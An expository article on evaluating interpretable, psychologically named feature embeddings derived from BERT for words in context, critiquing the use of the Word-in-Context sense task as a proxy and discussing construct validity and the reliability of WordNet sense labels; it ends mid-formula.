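# Evaluating interpretable embeddings of words in context without gold feature labels

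## Interpretable word features and the missing labels for words in context

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs can compare the meanings of words by doing arithmetic on their vectors. After training on a large body of text, the vectors for *violin* and *cello* are close together, and the vector for *tax* is far from both. In most embeddings, people can't interpret the individual numbers. An interpretable embedding replaces them with the values of named features, such as how strongly a word evokes sound or harm, so a person can read the vector directly and ask whether its values are correct. Psychologists have collected ratings that answer this question reasonably well for isolated words, but very few such ratings exist for words in particular sentences.

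### Static and contextual embeddings

Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each written form one vector regardless of the sentence. *Arm* gets a single vector although it can mean a limb or a weapon. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020) cites an estimate that roughly 7% of common English word forms have homonyms (unrelated meanings under one spelling) and that over 80% have several related meanings.

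A contextual embedding is a vector that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Studies in this literature often use BERT, a model trained largely to predict words masked out of a text. The large version of BERT has 24 layers, and each layer produces 1,024 numbers for each occurrence, so a word's vector depends on the layer as well as the sentence.

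Researchers usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling every number in one of the two vectors doesn't change it.

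A cosine measures how similar two embeddings are but does not show in what respects they differ. If two occurrences of *arm* have a similarity of 0.6, they may differ in their bodily associations, in how dangerous the thing is, or only in grammar. Looking at single dimensions does not help much, because training adjusts all 1,024 numbers together to improve word prediction, without tying any one of them to a named property. Information about loudness, for example, may be spread over many dimensions that also carry other information. Turton and colleagues make the same complaint about the usual remedies, which are to plot embeddings in two or three dimensions or measure the distances between them. These methods may show how embeddings are related, but not why.

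### Three sets of feature norms

Psychologists already had a readable format for word meaning called feature norms, which are feature values for words collected from human participants. Three English sets matter most here.

Binder, Conant, Humphries and colleagues (2016) published the Binder norms in *Toward a Brain-Based Componential Semantic Representation*. They chose 65 features to match known systems in the brain, including those for vision, sound, taste, limb movement, time, social interaction, emotion and need. Paid online workers rated 535 words (434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives) on each feature from 0 to 6. To rate a noun for colour, for example, workers reported how much they thought of the thing "as having a characteristic or defining color". Binder and colleagues discarded sessions that agreed poorly with the rest, which left about 29 raters per word. In the remaining sessions,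 an individual's 65 ratings for a word correlated at .785 on average with the group's mean ratings, which are the published values. The features overlap somewhat (Pleasant and Happy drew very similar ratings), but each has a plain name, and every word has a rating for nearly all of them.

For the McRae norms, participants listed the properties of a given noun rather than rating it, so the features are whatever people wrote. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, report that the set has 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features, many of them whole predicates, such as "has_bristles" and "used_on_hair" for a brush. A feature's value for a noun is the number of participants who named it, which is zero for most noun-feature pairs. A zero is weaker evidence that the feature does not apply than a zero in the Binder norms, because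 people leave out true properties that do not come to mind.

Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, extended this listing method to 4,436 words of all kinds and merged the McRae data into their own. They also reduced the answers to root words, so that "four legs" becomes two features and "leave", "leaving" and "left" become one. Chronis and colleagues count 3,981 distinct features in the resulting dataset.

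In these norms, a word with several meanings usually has one entry. The exceptions are 20 homonyms in the McRae norms, such as *hose* for watering and *hose* as legwear, which have separate entries. The McRae instructions limited participants to the noun. Buchanan and colleagues dropped that instruction because their list included several parts of speech and senses, and they let participants choose the meaning. Their instructions include a model answer for *duck* that runs from "is a bird" to "is edible" and doesn't mention lowering one's head.

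### From BERT vectors to named features

The Binder norms cover only 535 words, far too few for analysing ordinary text, and extending them by hand would be expensive. Instead, a program can learn the relation between embeddings and human ratings from the rated words, then compute ratings for all other words. These computed ratings are called derived features, and the embedding they are computed from is the source embedding. Turton and colleagues extended earlier work on static embeddings to contextual ones, using a four-step procedure.

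1. For each of the 535 Binder words, draw 250 random sentences that contain it from a large news-based corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark.
2. Run every sentence through BERT, take the vector for the target word at each layer, and average it over the sentences. The result is one vector per word and layer.
3. For each of the 65 features, train a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is the averaged vector of a word and its target is the mean human rating of that word on that feature.
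4. Give the trained networks the vector of a single occurrence in a single sentence. They return 65 numbers, which are the derived features of that occurrence.

Human ratings enter at step 3, and they also allow a test of it. Turton and colleagues split the words into 20 parts, trained on 19 of them and predicted the remaining 27 or so words, then rotated until every word had served as a test case. They scored the predictions with R-squared:

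R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the human rating of word i, ŷᵢ is its predicted rating, and ȳ is the mean rating. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean for every word, and a negative value means they are worse.

In Experiment 1a, which used the random sentences, the vectors from the best layer of BERT-large reached an R-squared of .679, averaged over the 65 features. The squared errors were about a third of those from guessing the mean. Numberbatch, a static embedding that draws on a human-made network of concepts as well as on text, reached .646. Part of this narrow gap may come from choosing the best layer, since BERT-large offered 25 candidates (24 layers and the input embeddings) and Numberbatch only one.

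Averaging over many sentences mixes a word's meanings, so in Experiment 1b Turton and colleagues tried to separate them. For each word, they hand-picked ten of the random sentences (which they now count as 200, not 250) that used the word in the sense the Binder ratings seemed to describe. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the mean R-squared at the best layer for BERT and three other language models. GPT-2 is the only one of the four that processes text in one direction.

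| Source embedding | 1a: random sentences | 1b: hand-picked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | .679 | .729 |
| RoBERTa-large | .674 | .741 |
| XLNet-large | .670 | .714 |
| GPT-2 medium | .616 | .643 |
| Numberbatch (static) | .646 | – |

All four language models improved on average, but scores varied widely between features. In Experiment 1a, Shape scored about .8 and Slow about .3. Scores differed far more between features than between models, so readers have better reason to trust some of the 65 derived feature names than others, whichever model supplied the source embedding.

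The result of .729 is not a fair forecast for unrated words because of how the sentences were chosen. Turton and colleagues inferred the intended sense of each word from its Binder scores, then chose sentences to match. The scores for *arm* suggested a limb, so they used sentences about limbs. They did this for test words as well as training words, so the inputs contained some information about the scores the networks had to predict. The leak is small, since knowing that *arm* means a limb is far from knowing its 65 ratings. The result is better evidence for the more modest claim that BERT vectors differ between senses and that averaging over the wrong senses blurs them. Even there, the hand-picked sentences may have helped simply because they were clearer than random ones.

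According to their survey methods, Binder and colleagues showed each rater the target word in one of two sentences written to convey its most frequent sense, although Turton and colleagues write that the participants did not rate words in a specific context. Experiment 1b might have been able to use those sentences to fix each word's sense, rather than inferring it from the scores. The sentences do not supply the missing labels, however, because both convey the same sense and Binder and colleagues averaged all the ratings together. The database on the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page has one 65-number entry per word.

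### Trained on words, used on occurrences

Linguists distinguish between a word type, which is the word in general, and its tokens, which are its individual occurrences in text. The training in step 3 and the R-squared scores are both based on types, but the purpose of derived features is to be used on tokens, as in step 4.

The Binder ratings for *arm*, for example, describe a limb, and during training the networks receive the average vector of *arm* with these ratings as the target. Suppose a user now gives them the vector for *arm* from the sentence "The inspectors photographed every arm in the warehouse." If BERT's embedding reflects the weapon sense, it will resemble those of other weapon words, and the networks may return a high value for Harm and a low one for Body. Those values would be plausible, but no one has rated *arm* in this sense, let alone in this sentence. There is therefore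 no gold label (a human-supplied value that could count as correct) to settle whether Harm should be 4.1 or 5.6, or whether Upper Limb should fall to nearly nothing or stay high because people hold weapons in their hands.

The type-level score cannot substitute for labels on words in context either. Numberbatch has one vector for *arm* and would return identical features for the limb and the weapon, so it cannot tell occurrences apart. It still scored .646 on the Binder words, close behind BERT. A high R-squared in this setting depends mostly on telling *arm* from *theory* and *trumpet*, which a method can do well with no sensitivity to context. The networks also trained on averages over ten or 250 sentences, in which the peculiarities of any one sentence largely cancel out. A single occurrence keeps its peculiarities, and the score on averaged vectors does not measure how the networks handle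 them.

Chronis and colleagues also train on types and then project single tokens into the feature space. They tried to reduce the mismatch by sorting up to 200 occurrences of each word into five clusters, which correspond roughly to different usages, and training on the clusters instead of one overall average. This makes the inputs more detailed but doesn't change the targets, because in two of their three mapping methods each of the five clusters becomes a training example with the same word-level features. If one cluster of *arm* contained the weapon uses, the limb features would still count as the correct answer for it. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that such clusters may represent meanings that are absent from the norms.

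More recent work with much larger models still uses word-level targets. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, looked for 58 psychological and lexical features in every layer of ten language models, from BERT-large to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences. A linear regression then predicted the human value of each feature from these vectors. As a control, they repeated every regression with the values shuffled among the words and subtracted the shuffled R-squared from the real one, calling the difference selectivity.

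The two methods that supplied context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 over the bare word and improved it for all 58 features. Averaging over natural sentences did better than the fixed question, and the final layer was never the best source. However, the target was a single value per word under all three methods, and the vectors from the 50 sentences were averaged before any prediction. The shuffled control guards against regressions that would fit any set of values. It does not show whether the vector of one occurrence yields the right features for that occurrence, which the study did not set out to test.

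Interpretable features of words in context are hard to evaluate because almost no datasets of feature norms in context exist. Chronis and colleagues say there are none, but psychologists have rated some adjectives paired with different nouns on a few sensory features. Some researchers have skipped evaluation in context. Another option is a proxy task, which has labels and which good features should help with. For example, Turton and colleagues used derived features to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Researchers can also ask people to rate words in sentences, or inspect the derived features of particular occurrences and judge whether the values make sense.

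## Word-sense disambiguation as an indirect test

Turton and colleagues describe their proxy task as word-sense disambiguation (WSD), which means choosing the listed sense that a word has in a given sentence. But they use the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset, where the related task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and this difference affects how to interpret their result.

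### Choosing a sense and comparing two uses

A WSD system receives a word in a sentence together with a sense inventory, a fixed list of the word's senses. For English, the list usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database with more than 200,000 pairings of words and senses. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write the task as

s* = argmax P(sᵢ | w, c), over all sᵢ in S(w)

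Here w is the word, c is its context and S(w) is the list of its senses. The system estimates the probability of each listed sense and returns the most probable one.

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, tested a simple way to disambiguate word senses with contextual embeddings. They ran sentences with human-labelled word senses through BERT and stored the vector of each labelled occurrence. For each new occurrence, they found the stored occurrence of the same word with the highest cosine similarity and copied its label. For example, a new occurrence of *arm* is labelled "weapon" if the nearest stored *arm* has that label.

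This method scored 76.1% on SensEval-2 and 78.6% on SensEval-3, two test sets that came with their own training sentences, compared with 54.8% and 59.0% for always choosing a word's most frequent sense. Its lead over that baseline fell from about 20 points to between 10 and 12 on two other test sets, which had no matching training sentences. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. When a sense has few labelled examples, the nearest vector is more likely to be close for another reason, such as similar sentence structure. The networks that produce derived features take the same vectors as input, so those features may pick up such similarities too.

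*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) does not require systems to choose from a list of senses. The system sees two sentences that share a noun or verb and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, *bed* has different meanings in a sentence about rubbish in a river and a sentence about sleeping, while *window* means a stretch of time in both sentences of another pair. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took the sentences from usage examples in WordNet, VerbNet (a database of verbs) and Wiktionary. They labelled a pair "same" if the source listed both examples under one sense, and they removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet. Half the pairs in each part of the dataset are "same", so guessing scores 50% on average. Four people who each labelled 100 pairs without seeing a list of senses averaged 80%.

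Unlike the type-level R-squared scores, WiC tests whether an embedding is sensitive to context. A static embedding such as Numberbatch gives a cosine of 1 for every pair, so it cannot beat guessing. Any result clearly above 50% therefore requires some use of context.

But that sensitivity need not concern the target word. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also tried a baseline that ignores which word is the target. It averages the static vectors of all the words in each sentence and compares the two averages, and it reached 58.7%. Presumably, sentences on similar topics tend to use a word in the same sense, so comparing topics is enough to score almost nine points above chance.

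A WSD system can solve WiC by choosing a sense for the target word in each sentence and checking whether the two senses match. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) does this, choosing each sense by nearest neighbour. Zhou and colleagues cite Hauer and Kondrak's argument that the two tasks reduce to each other, provided differences in meaning correspond to differences between senses.

Even so, WSD and WiC are not equally hard in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested six older open language models on 20 ambiguous words, using a coarse list of senses. When the models had the list in both tasks and explained each answer before giving it, they averaged 92.7% on WSD and 84.9% on WiC. Without the list, the WiC average fell to 78.5%. Mistral-7B, the weakest model, gained most from solving WiC by way of WSD. Its WiC score rose from 61.5% to 82.3% when it first chose a sense for each sentence and a program then compared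 the choices. A model can therefore score poorly on WiC because it fails to compare the senses correctly, as well as because it fails to recognise them.

When nearest-neighbour WSD uses cosines, a new occurrence of *arm* only has to be closer to one group of *arm* sentences than to another. A cosine method for WiC instead needs a cutoff for how similar two uses must be to count as the same sense, and it applies the same cutoff to *arm*, *bed* and *justify*. Because senses lie closer together for some words than for others, a single cutoff will misjudge some pairs even if the embeddings are good.

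### Experiment 3

In their Experiment 3, Turton and colleagues used WiC to compare derived features with the BERT embeddings behind them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run both sentences of a pair through BERT-large and extract the vectors of the target word.
2. Give these vectors to the networks from Experiment 1b, which had learned from hand-picked sentences. For each feature, use the BERT layer that had predicted it best. This gives 65 derived features for each occurrence.
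3. Compute the cosine between the two sets of 65 numbers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training pairs with this cosine as its only input, then use it to label the pairs in the development set, a separate part of WiC.

A logistic regression turns its input into a probability:

P(same) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × cosine))

The training pairs determine a and b. With only one input and a positive b, the probability exceeds .5 exactly when the cosine exceeds −a/b, so the regression is equivalent to a single cutoff on the cosine. For comparison, Turton and colleagues repeated steps 3 and 4 with the raw BERT-large vectors, one layer at a time.

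The only human feature ratings in this procedure are those used to train the networks. Nobody rated how harmful or loud anything in the WiC sentences was, and the WiC labels cover only word sense.

Turton and colleagues report accuracy, which is the share of pairs labelled correctly, and F1. F1 combines precision, the share of "same" answers that are right, with recall, the share of truly "same" pairs that the method finds:

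F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "same", without using the sentences, has a recall of 1 and, on balanced data, a precision of .5. Its F1 is then 2 × .5 × 1 / 1.5, or .667.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | "Same" pairs recognised | "Different" pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "same" | .50 | .667 | 100% | 0% |
| Raw BERT-large, layer 21 | .68 | .71 | about 78% | about 58% |
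| Derived features | .67 | .71 | about 81% | about 53% |

The paper does not report the percentages for the two BERT methods. They can be calculated from accuracy and F1 if the set is balanced and F1 refers to the "same" answers, as is usual. Because the published scores are rounded, each percentage is uncertain by three or four points.

An F1 of .71 is only about four points better than answering "same" every time, while an accuracy of .67 is 17 points better. The two measures differ so much because the derived features led to the answer "same" in nearly two thirds of all pairs, which helps recall and therefore F1. When a word changed sense, its derived features stayed above the cutoff almost half the time. A higher cutoff would catch more of these changes, but it would also misclassify more pairs in which the word keeps its sense.

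These figures come from the 2020 preprint. Turton and colleagues published a later version in August 2021, in the proceedings of a workshop on representation learning. They reworded the abstract to describe the result as feature values derived from contextual embeddings, and dropped the statement that the new embeddings "can aid in understanding semantic differences between words in context".

### How close the two results are

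The released WiC dataset has 638 development pairs. An earlier version had 702, according to *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019). The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(.68 × .32 / 638) ≈ .018

The standard error is about 1.8 points with either version of the dataset. The 95% interval for the derived features' accuracy is about 63% to 71%, which is above both chance and the topic baseline of 58.7%, though Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did not measure that figure on the development set.

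The derived features scored one point below raw BERT, a gap of about six pairs. Because both methods labelled the same pairs, the uncertainty of this gap depends on how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the data would be compatible with the derived features being anywhere from 3.5 points worse than raw BERT to 1.5 points better. Turton and colleagues reasonably describe the two as performing comparably, but the experiment is too small to show that they are equal.

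The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Turton and colleagues scored raw BERT at each of 24 layers and report the best one, layer 21, on the same development set they used to find it, so some of raw BERT's lead may be luck. If all 24 layers were equally good and made independent errors, the best score would exceed their true accuracy by about two standard errors, or 3.6 points. The real gain from picking the best layer must be smaller, because neighbouring layers make many of the same errors. The derived features had no such gain, because Turton and colleagues chose the layers for them by how well those layers predicted the Binder ratings. However, the 65 derived features could draw on several layers at once, while each raw score came from one layer.

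However these effects balance, the result supports the limited conclusion that most of the sense information that cosine similarity can detect in the raw 1,024-dimensional vectors was still detectable after compression to 65 features. The networks had learned only from word-level ratings, so the compression could easily have removed whatever distinguishes two uses of a word.

### From a good score to correct features

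Turton and colleagues draw a further conclusion. Earlier work had found that raw BERT embeddings capture meaning in context, and the derived features do about as well. In their view, this suggests that the derived embeddings "capture the semantic features of words in specific contexts". The reasoning depends on a connection between senses and features:

1. Different senses of a word differ in their features. The weapon sense of *arm*, for example, involves more harm than the limb sense.
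2. Correct derived features would therefore separate the senses and do well on WiC.
3. The derived features do separate the senses.
4. So the derived features are correct.

The first two steps are plausible, although sense labels have their own faults and features can vary within a sense. Step 3 is only partly true, because the method missed almost half of the changes of sense. The larger problem is that step 4 does not follow from the other three. Step 2 is that correct features will separate the senses. Inferring from this that features which separate the senses are correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because incorrect features might separate them too.

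The argument can still work as a matter of probability, but only if incorrect features would probably fail the test. Bayes' rule makes the condition exact. Suppose that "correct" means close to the ratings people would give for that occurrence, and "pass" means scoring about as well as raw BERT. Then

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / [P(pass | correct) × P(correct) + P(pass | incorrect) × P(incorrect)]

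Suppose someone thinks, before the test, that the features are equally likely to be correct or incorrect. The pass rates here are invented for illustration.

| Pass rate of correct features | Pass rate of incorrect features | P(correct) after a pass | P(correct) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .8 | .53 | .33 |
| .9 | .2 | .82 | .11 |

If incorrect features pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the features are correct only from .50 to .53, or .45 / (.45 + .40). If incorrect features pass 20% of the time, a pass raises it to .82, or .45 / (.45 + .10). Correct features pass at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often incorrect features pass, which Experiment 3 did not measure.

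The less favourable case seems closer to the truth, because the BERT vectors already separate senses with an accuracy of .68 before any features are derived from them. Features derived from these vectors can therefore separate senses even when they are incorrect. For example, a change of sense might change the values of the wrong features.

Under the less favourable pass rates, WiC is still useful for rejecting features. A failure would lower the probability from .50 to .33, a much larger change than a pass produces, because features that were the same for a river bed and a bed for sleeping would describe neither well. Five passes on fully independent tests of this quality would raise the probability only to .64, much less than one pass on the more demanding test would. Several datasets of sentence pairs with sense labels would not be independent, since incorrect features that passed one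 would probably pass the rest.

Turton and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They write that WSD does not directly measure how well their method predicts Binder features in context, and they call it "an indirect measure through the 'quality' of the embeddings". They also limit their conclusion to "the bounds of the WSD task".

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s, because no one can look up a person's true level of anxiety to check a questionnaire score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to defend such a score. They called the unobservable quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers study it when they have no definite criterion for a quality and "must use indirect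 measures". For derived features, the score might be a Harm value of 4.1 for *arm* in one sentence, and the construct is how strongly *arm* evokes harm there.

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show how indirect evidence can build up. Suppose scores on test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the same news. Deciding between the two takes other kinds of evidence. The anxiety interpretation gains support if X also correlates with an established anxiety scale and with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students. It gains further support if X has almost no correlation with vocational aims or social class, because a measure of ambition should be related to both.

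Later writers use "convergent evidence" for the presence of correlations that should exist, and "discriminant evidence" for the absence of correlations that should not. Experiment 3 provides only convergent evidence, by showing that the derived features are related to sense distinctions, as correct features should be. A test would serve the same purpose as the ambition findings only if features with BERT's sensitivity to sense but the wrong values would fail it. Cronbach and Meehl also give more weight to successful predictions about very different matters than to repeated success on similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all. Even then, in their view, researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

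In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Experiment 3 has the second weakness, because Turton and colleagues give its two accuracies without an error range. Bean and colleagues also recommend separately measuring the side skills that contribute to a score. In WiC, one such skill would be recognising that two sentences share a topic.

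A score can be stable and useful for prediction while tracking the wrong property. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found this problem in statistical models designed to extract general abilities from many benchmark scores. The extracted "abilities" often reflected the size of the language model, because larger models do better at almost everything. WiC scores could similarly reflect the quality of the source embedding. Features derived from a better language model could score higher because the new source separates senses more sharply, even if the Harm or Body values are no more accurate.

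Whether this matters depends on what the features are for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes to Nanda and colleagues the pragmatic view that a proxy task is good enough if success on it brings progress towards the final goal. The paper objects that a proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the goal. Someone who wants to sort sentences by word sense can accept the pragmatic view, since WiC tests almost exactly that ability. But the raw BERT vectors would sort them about as well, and the purpose of named features is to let people read them. A reader who sees a Harm value of 4.1 and concludes that the sentence presents *arm* as dangerous relies on the value itself, which WiC does not check.

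The objection applies to each feature separately. Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and they want evidence for each kind of inference people draw from a test. Their example is a questionnaire that scores people's interest in various occupations. If students with high engineering scores mostly become engineers, this gives only weak support to the art score, but if thirty scores all predicted careers correctly, it would be unreasonable to distrust the thirty-first. Readers can draw 65 kinds of inference from derived features, and the type-level results suggest that some are much safer than others. Experiment 3 combines all 65 features into one cosine before any comparison with a label, so its result does not confirm any one of these kinds of inference separately.

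## What sense labels can and cannot say about features

The argument from WiC to correct features assumed that different senses of a word have different features. The scoring also assumes that uses of a word with the same sense have similar features, because derived features get the "same" pairs right only if they are similar. Both assumptions are reasonable for the limb and weapon senses of *arm*. They fail for many other words, partly because lexicographers draw some sense boundaries in debatable places, and partly because a word's features can change while its sense stays the same.

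### How WordNet divides senses

WordNet groups words that share a meaning into sets, and each set that contains a word counts as one of that word's senses. WordNet's editors split the meanings of many words finely. The verb *run* has more than 40 senses, and Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados note that several of them, such as "move fast" and "travel rapidly", describe similar concepts. The noun *field* has 17 senses. *Week* has one sense for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on a Sunday. *However* has separate senses for concession and contrast.

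Ordinary dictionaries distinguish fewer senses than WordNet. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared sense divisions for 100 words with several meanings. WordNet averaged 4.44 senses per word, and five professional dictionaries averaged 3.24. Most of the team work for Glite, which builds a dictionary for language learners and has its own coarser sense inventory.

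### How far people agree

Three professional lexicographers working with Philippov and colleagues independently chose WordNet senses for 363 words in context. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was .537:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of agreeing pairs of choices and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. When Philippov and colleagues regraded the same choices under Glite's coarser senses, full agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to .740. Merging senses also makes accidental agreement more likely, but agreement still rose from .43 to .60 under a stricter correction for this.

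These items were unusually hard. Philippov and colleagues picked them from a test set of 4,917 because the outputs of at least six of eight versions of the language model GPT-5.5 conflicted with the existing label. Agreement should be higher on ordinary items. In a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues, which Philippov and colleagues cite, a human expert matched the labels on about 91% of a random sample of 400 items from the same test set.

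In one disputed case, a court wrote that there was "no evidence" a jury had acted out of passion. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of *evidence*, a basis for belief, and the third chose the legal sense because the context was a court ruling. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them probably shouldn't change how strongly the word evokes sound, harm or time.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs with close senses from WiC. Annotators matched the labels of only 57% of the removed pairs, compared with 80% of the pairs that stayed. Two annotators who labelled the same 50 remaining pairs agreed on 80% of them. If both used the two answers equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, so their kappa would be .6.

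In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) gave six WiC pairs to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen.

| Word | Uses | WiC label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a dead phone line; a dedicated line | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | a mother's love; the theatre as a first love | different | 9 | 16 |
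| work | dough that does not work easily; work the phones | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | fall asleep; fall to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life; a clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
| take | take sugar in coffee; take a reading | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority contradicted the label in three of the six cases. Six pairs are too few to show how common such cases are, and Declerck and colleagues used the experiment to make a point about debatable items. But the vote on *picture* was not close, so features that treated its two uses as alike would match most participants' judgment and still be marked wrong.

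Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in a larger sample. They built a new set of WiC-style pairs from WordNet and had annotators review 140 language model answers that didn't match the labels. The annotators judged 76 of these answers correct. They could read the model's explanation before judging, which may have persuaded them in some cases, but mistaken labels clearly account for some of the apparent errors.

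### Current results on sense labels

Wiedemann and colleagues scored 76% to 79% with BERT vectors in 2019. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises studies from 2025, in which the best language models approached the accuracy of specialised WSD systems but still trailed expert annotators. On the random sample of 400 items, for example, GPT-4o scored 82.5%, about nine points below the human expert.

The newest models score much higher, but the size of the gain depends on the labels. Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers to the same 4,861 items against three sets of labels: the original ones, a correction from 2022, and their own correction, which changed 211 labels where at least two lexicographers agreed on a different sense.

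| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH (specialised system) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC (specialised system) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

SANDWiCH came first on the original labels but fell about ten points behind the language models on the latest ones, although no system's answers had changed. The latest correction may favour language models somewhat, because the lexicographers reviewed only labels that GPT-5.5 had disputed. However, Claude Fable 5, which came out after those labels were selected, gained 3.3 points from the correction, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

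The models were also given WordNet's definitions and only had to choose among them, so their scores don't carry over to features that a small network computes from BERT vectors. But the table does help interpret the one-point gap between derived features and raw BERT on WiC. Changing the labels shifted some WSD systems' scores by up to ten points and reversed their ranking, so a gap that small could easily depend on which debatable labels a test set contains.

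### Shifts within a sense, and senses with the same features

Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because senses and features divide meaning differently. Homonymous senses are unrelated, like *bat* the mammal and *bat* the sports equipment, while polysemous senses are related, like *chicken* the animal and *chicken* the meat. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) gives these examples and cites psychological theories in which people treat homonymy and polysemy as ends of a continuous scale.

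A word's meaning can also shift within one sense. In "She peeled the lemon" and "She put the lemon in the bag", *lemon* means the fruit, so a WSD dataset would give both uses the same label. But peeling a lemon involves feeling its skin and smelling its oil, while putting it in a bag mainly involves its size and weight. People rating *lemon* in these sentences might well give it higher values for Touch and Smell in the first. WiC contains similar cases. For example, it labels *air* "same" in "air pollution" and "let in some air", although the air in the first phrase is harmful and the air in the second is presumably fresh.

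Two senses can also have the same features. The Binder norms cover Time, Duration and Number, but none of their 65 features concerns the day on which a period starts. A rater would therefore have little reason to score *week* differently in the two WordNet senses that differ only in the starting day.

A small calculation shows how both cases can count against accurate features. Suppose people would rate *lemon* as follows on four features (the numbers are invented):

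| Use | Touch | Smell | Colour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peeled the lemon | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| put the lemon in the bag | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The cosine between the two uses is 38 / (9 × 5.48), or .77. The two senses of *week* have identical ratings, so their cosine is 1. Derived features that matched these ratings perfectly would therefore make the same-sense pair less similar than the different-sense pair. A program would miss the change of sense in *week* at any cutoff, and with a cutoff above .77 it would also get *lemon* wrong. Across all 65 features, the cosine for *lemon* would be closer to 1 because most of its features would hardly change, but it would still be lower than the cosine for *week*.

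WiC should contain few pairs like the two senses of *week*, since its makers removed close senses. Pairs like *lemon* remain because no sense inventory records the difference. Zhou and colleagues give the example of *club*, where a social or sports club and a decision-making body are labelled "same". A model that separated the two lost a point, as would features that differed between them, for instance in how consequential the club seems.

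The result also depends on the feature set. The Buchanan norms have thousands of features, so they can separate some senses that the 65 general Binder features cannot. Binder features may therefore score lower only because the set is coarser, even if their values are just as accurate.

Such mismatches make both a pass and a failure weaker evidence about whether the features are correct. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, if they lowered the pass rate of correct features from 90% to 80%, the same rate as for incorrect features, neither result would change the probability that the features are correct.

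### Grading the distance between senses

One possible repair is to replace the labels "same" and "different" with a degree of similarity. Features would then have to differ a lot for distant senses and only a little for close ones, so a debatable boundary would matter less. WordNet offers a way to do this because it arranges its nouns in a tree, from very general categories at the top to specific ones below. Wu and Palmer proposed the usual measure in 1994:

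sim(s₁, s₂) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(s₁) + depth(s₂))

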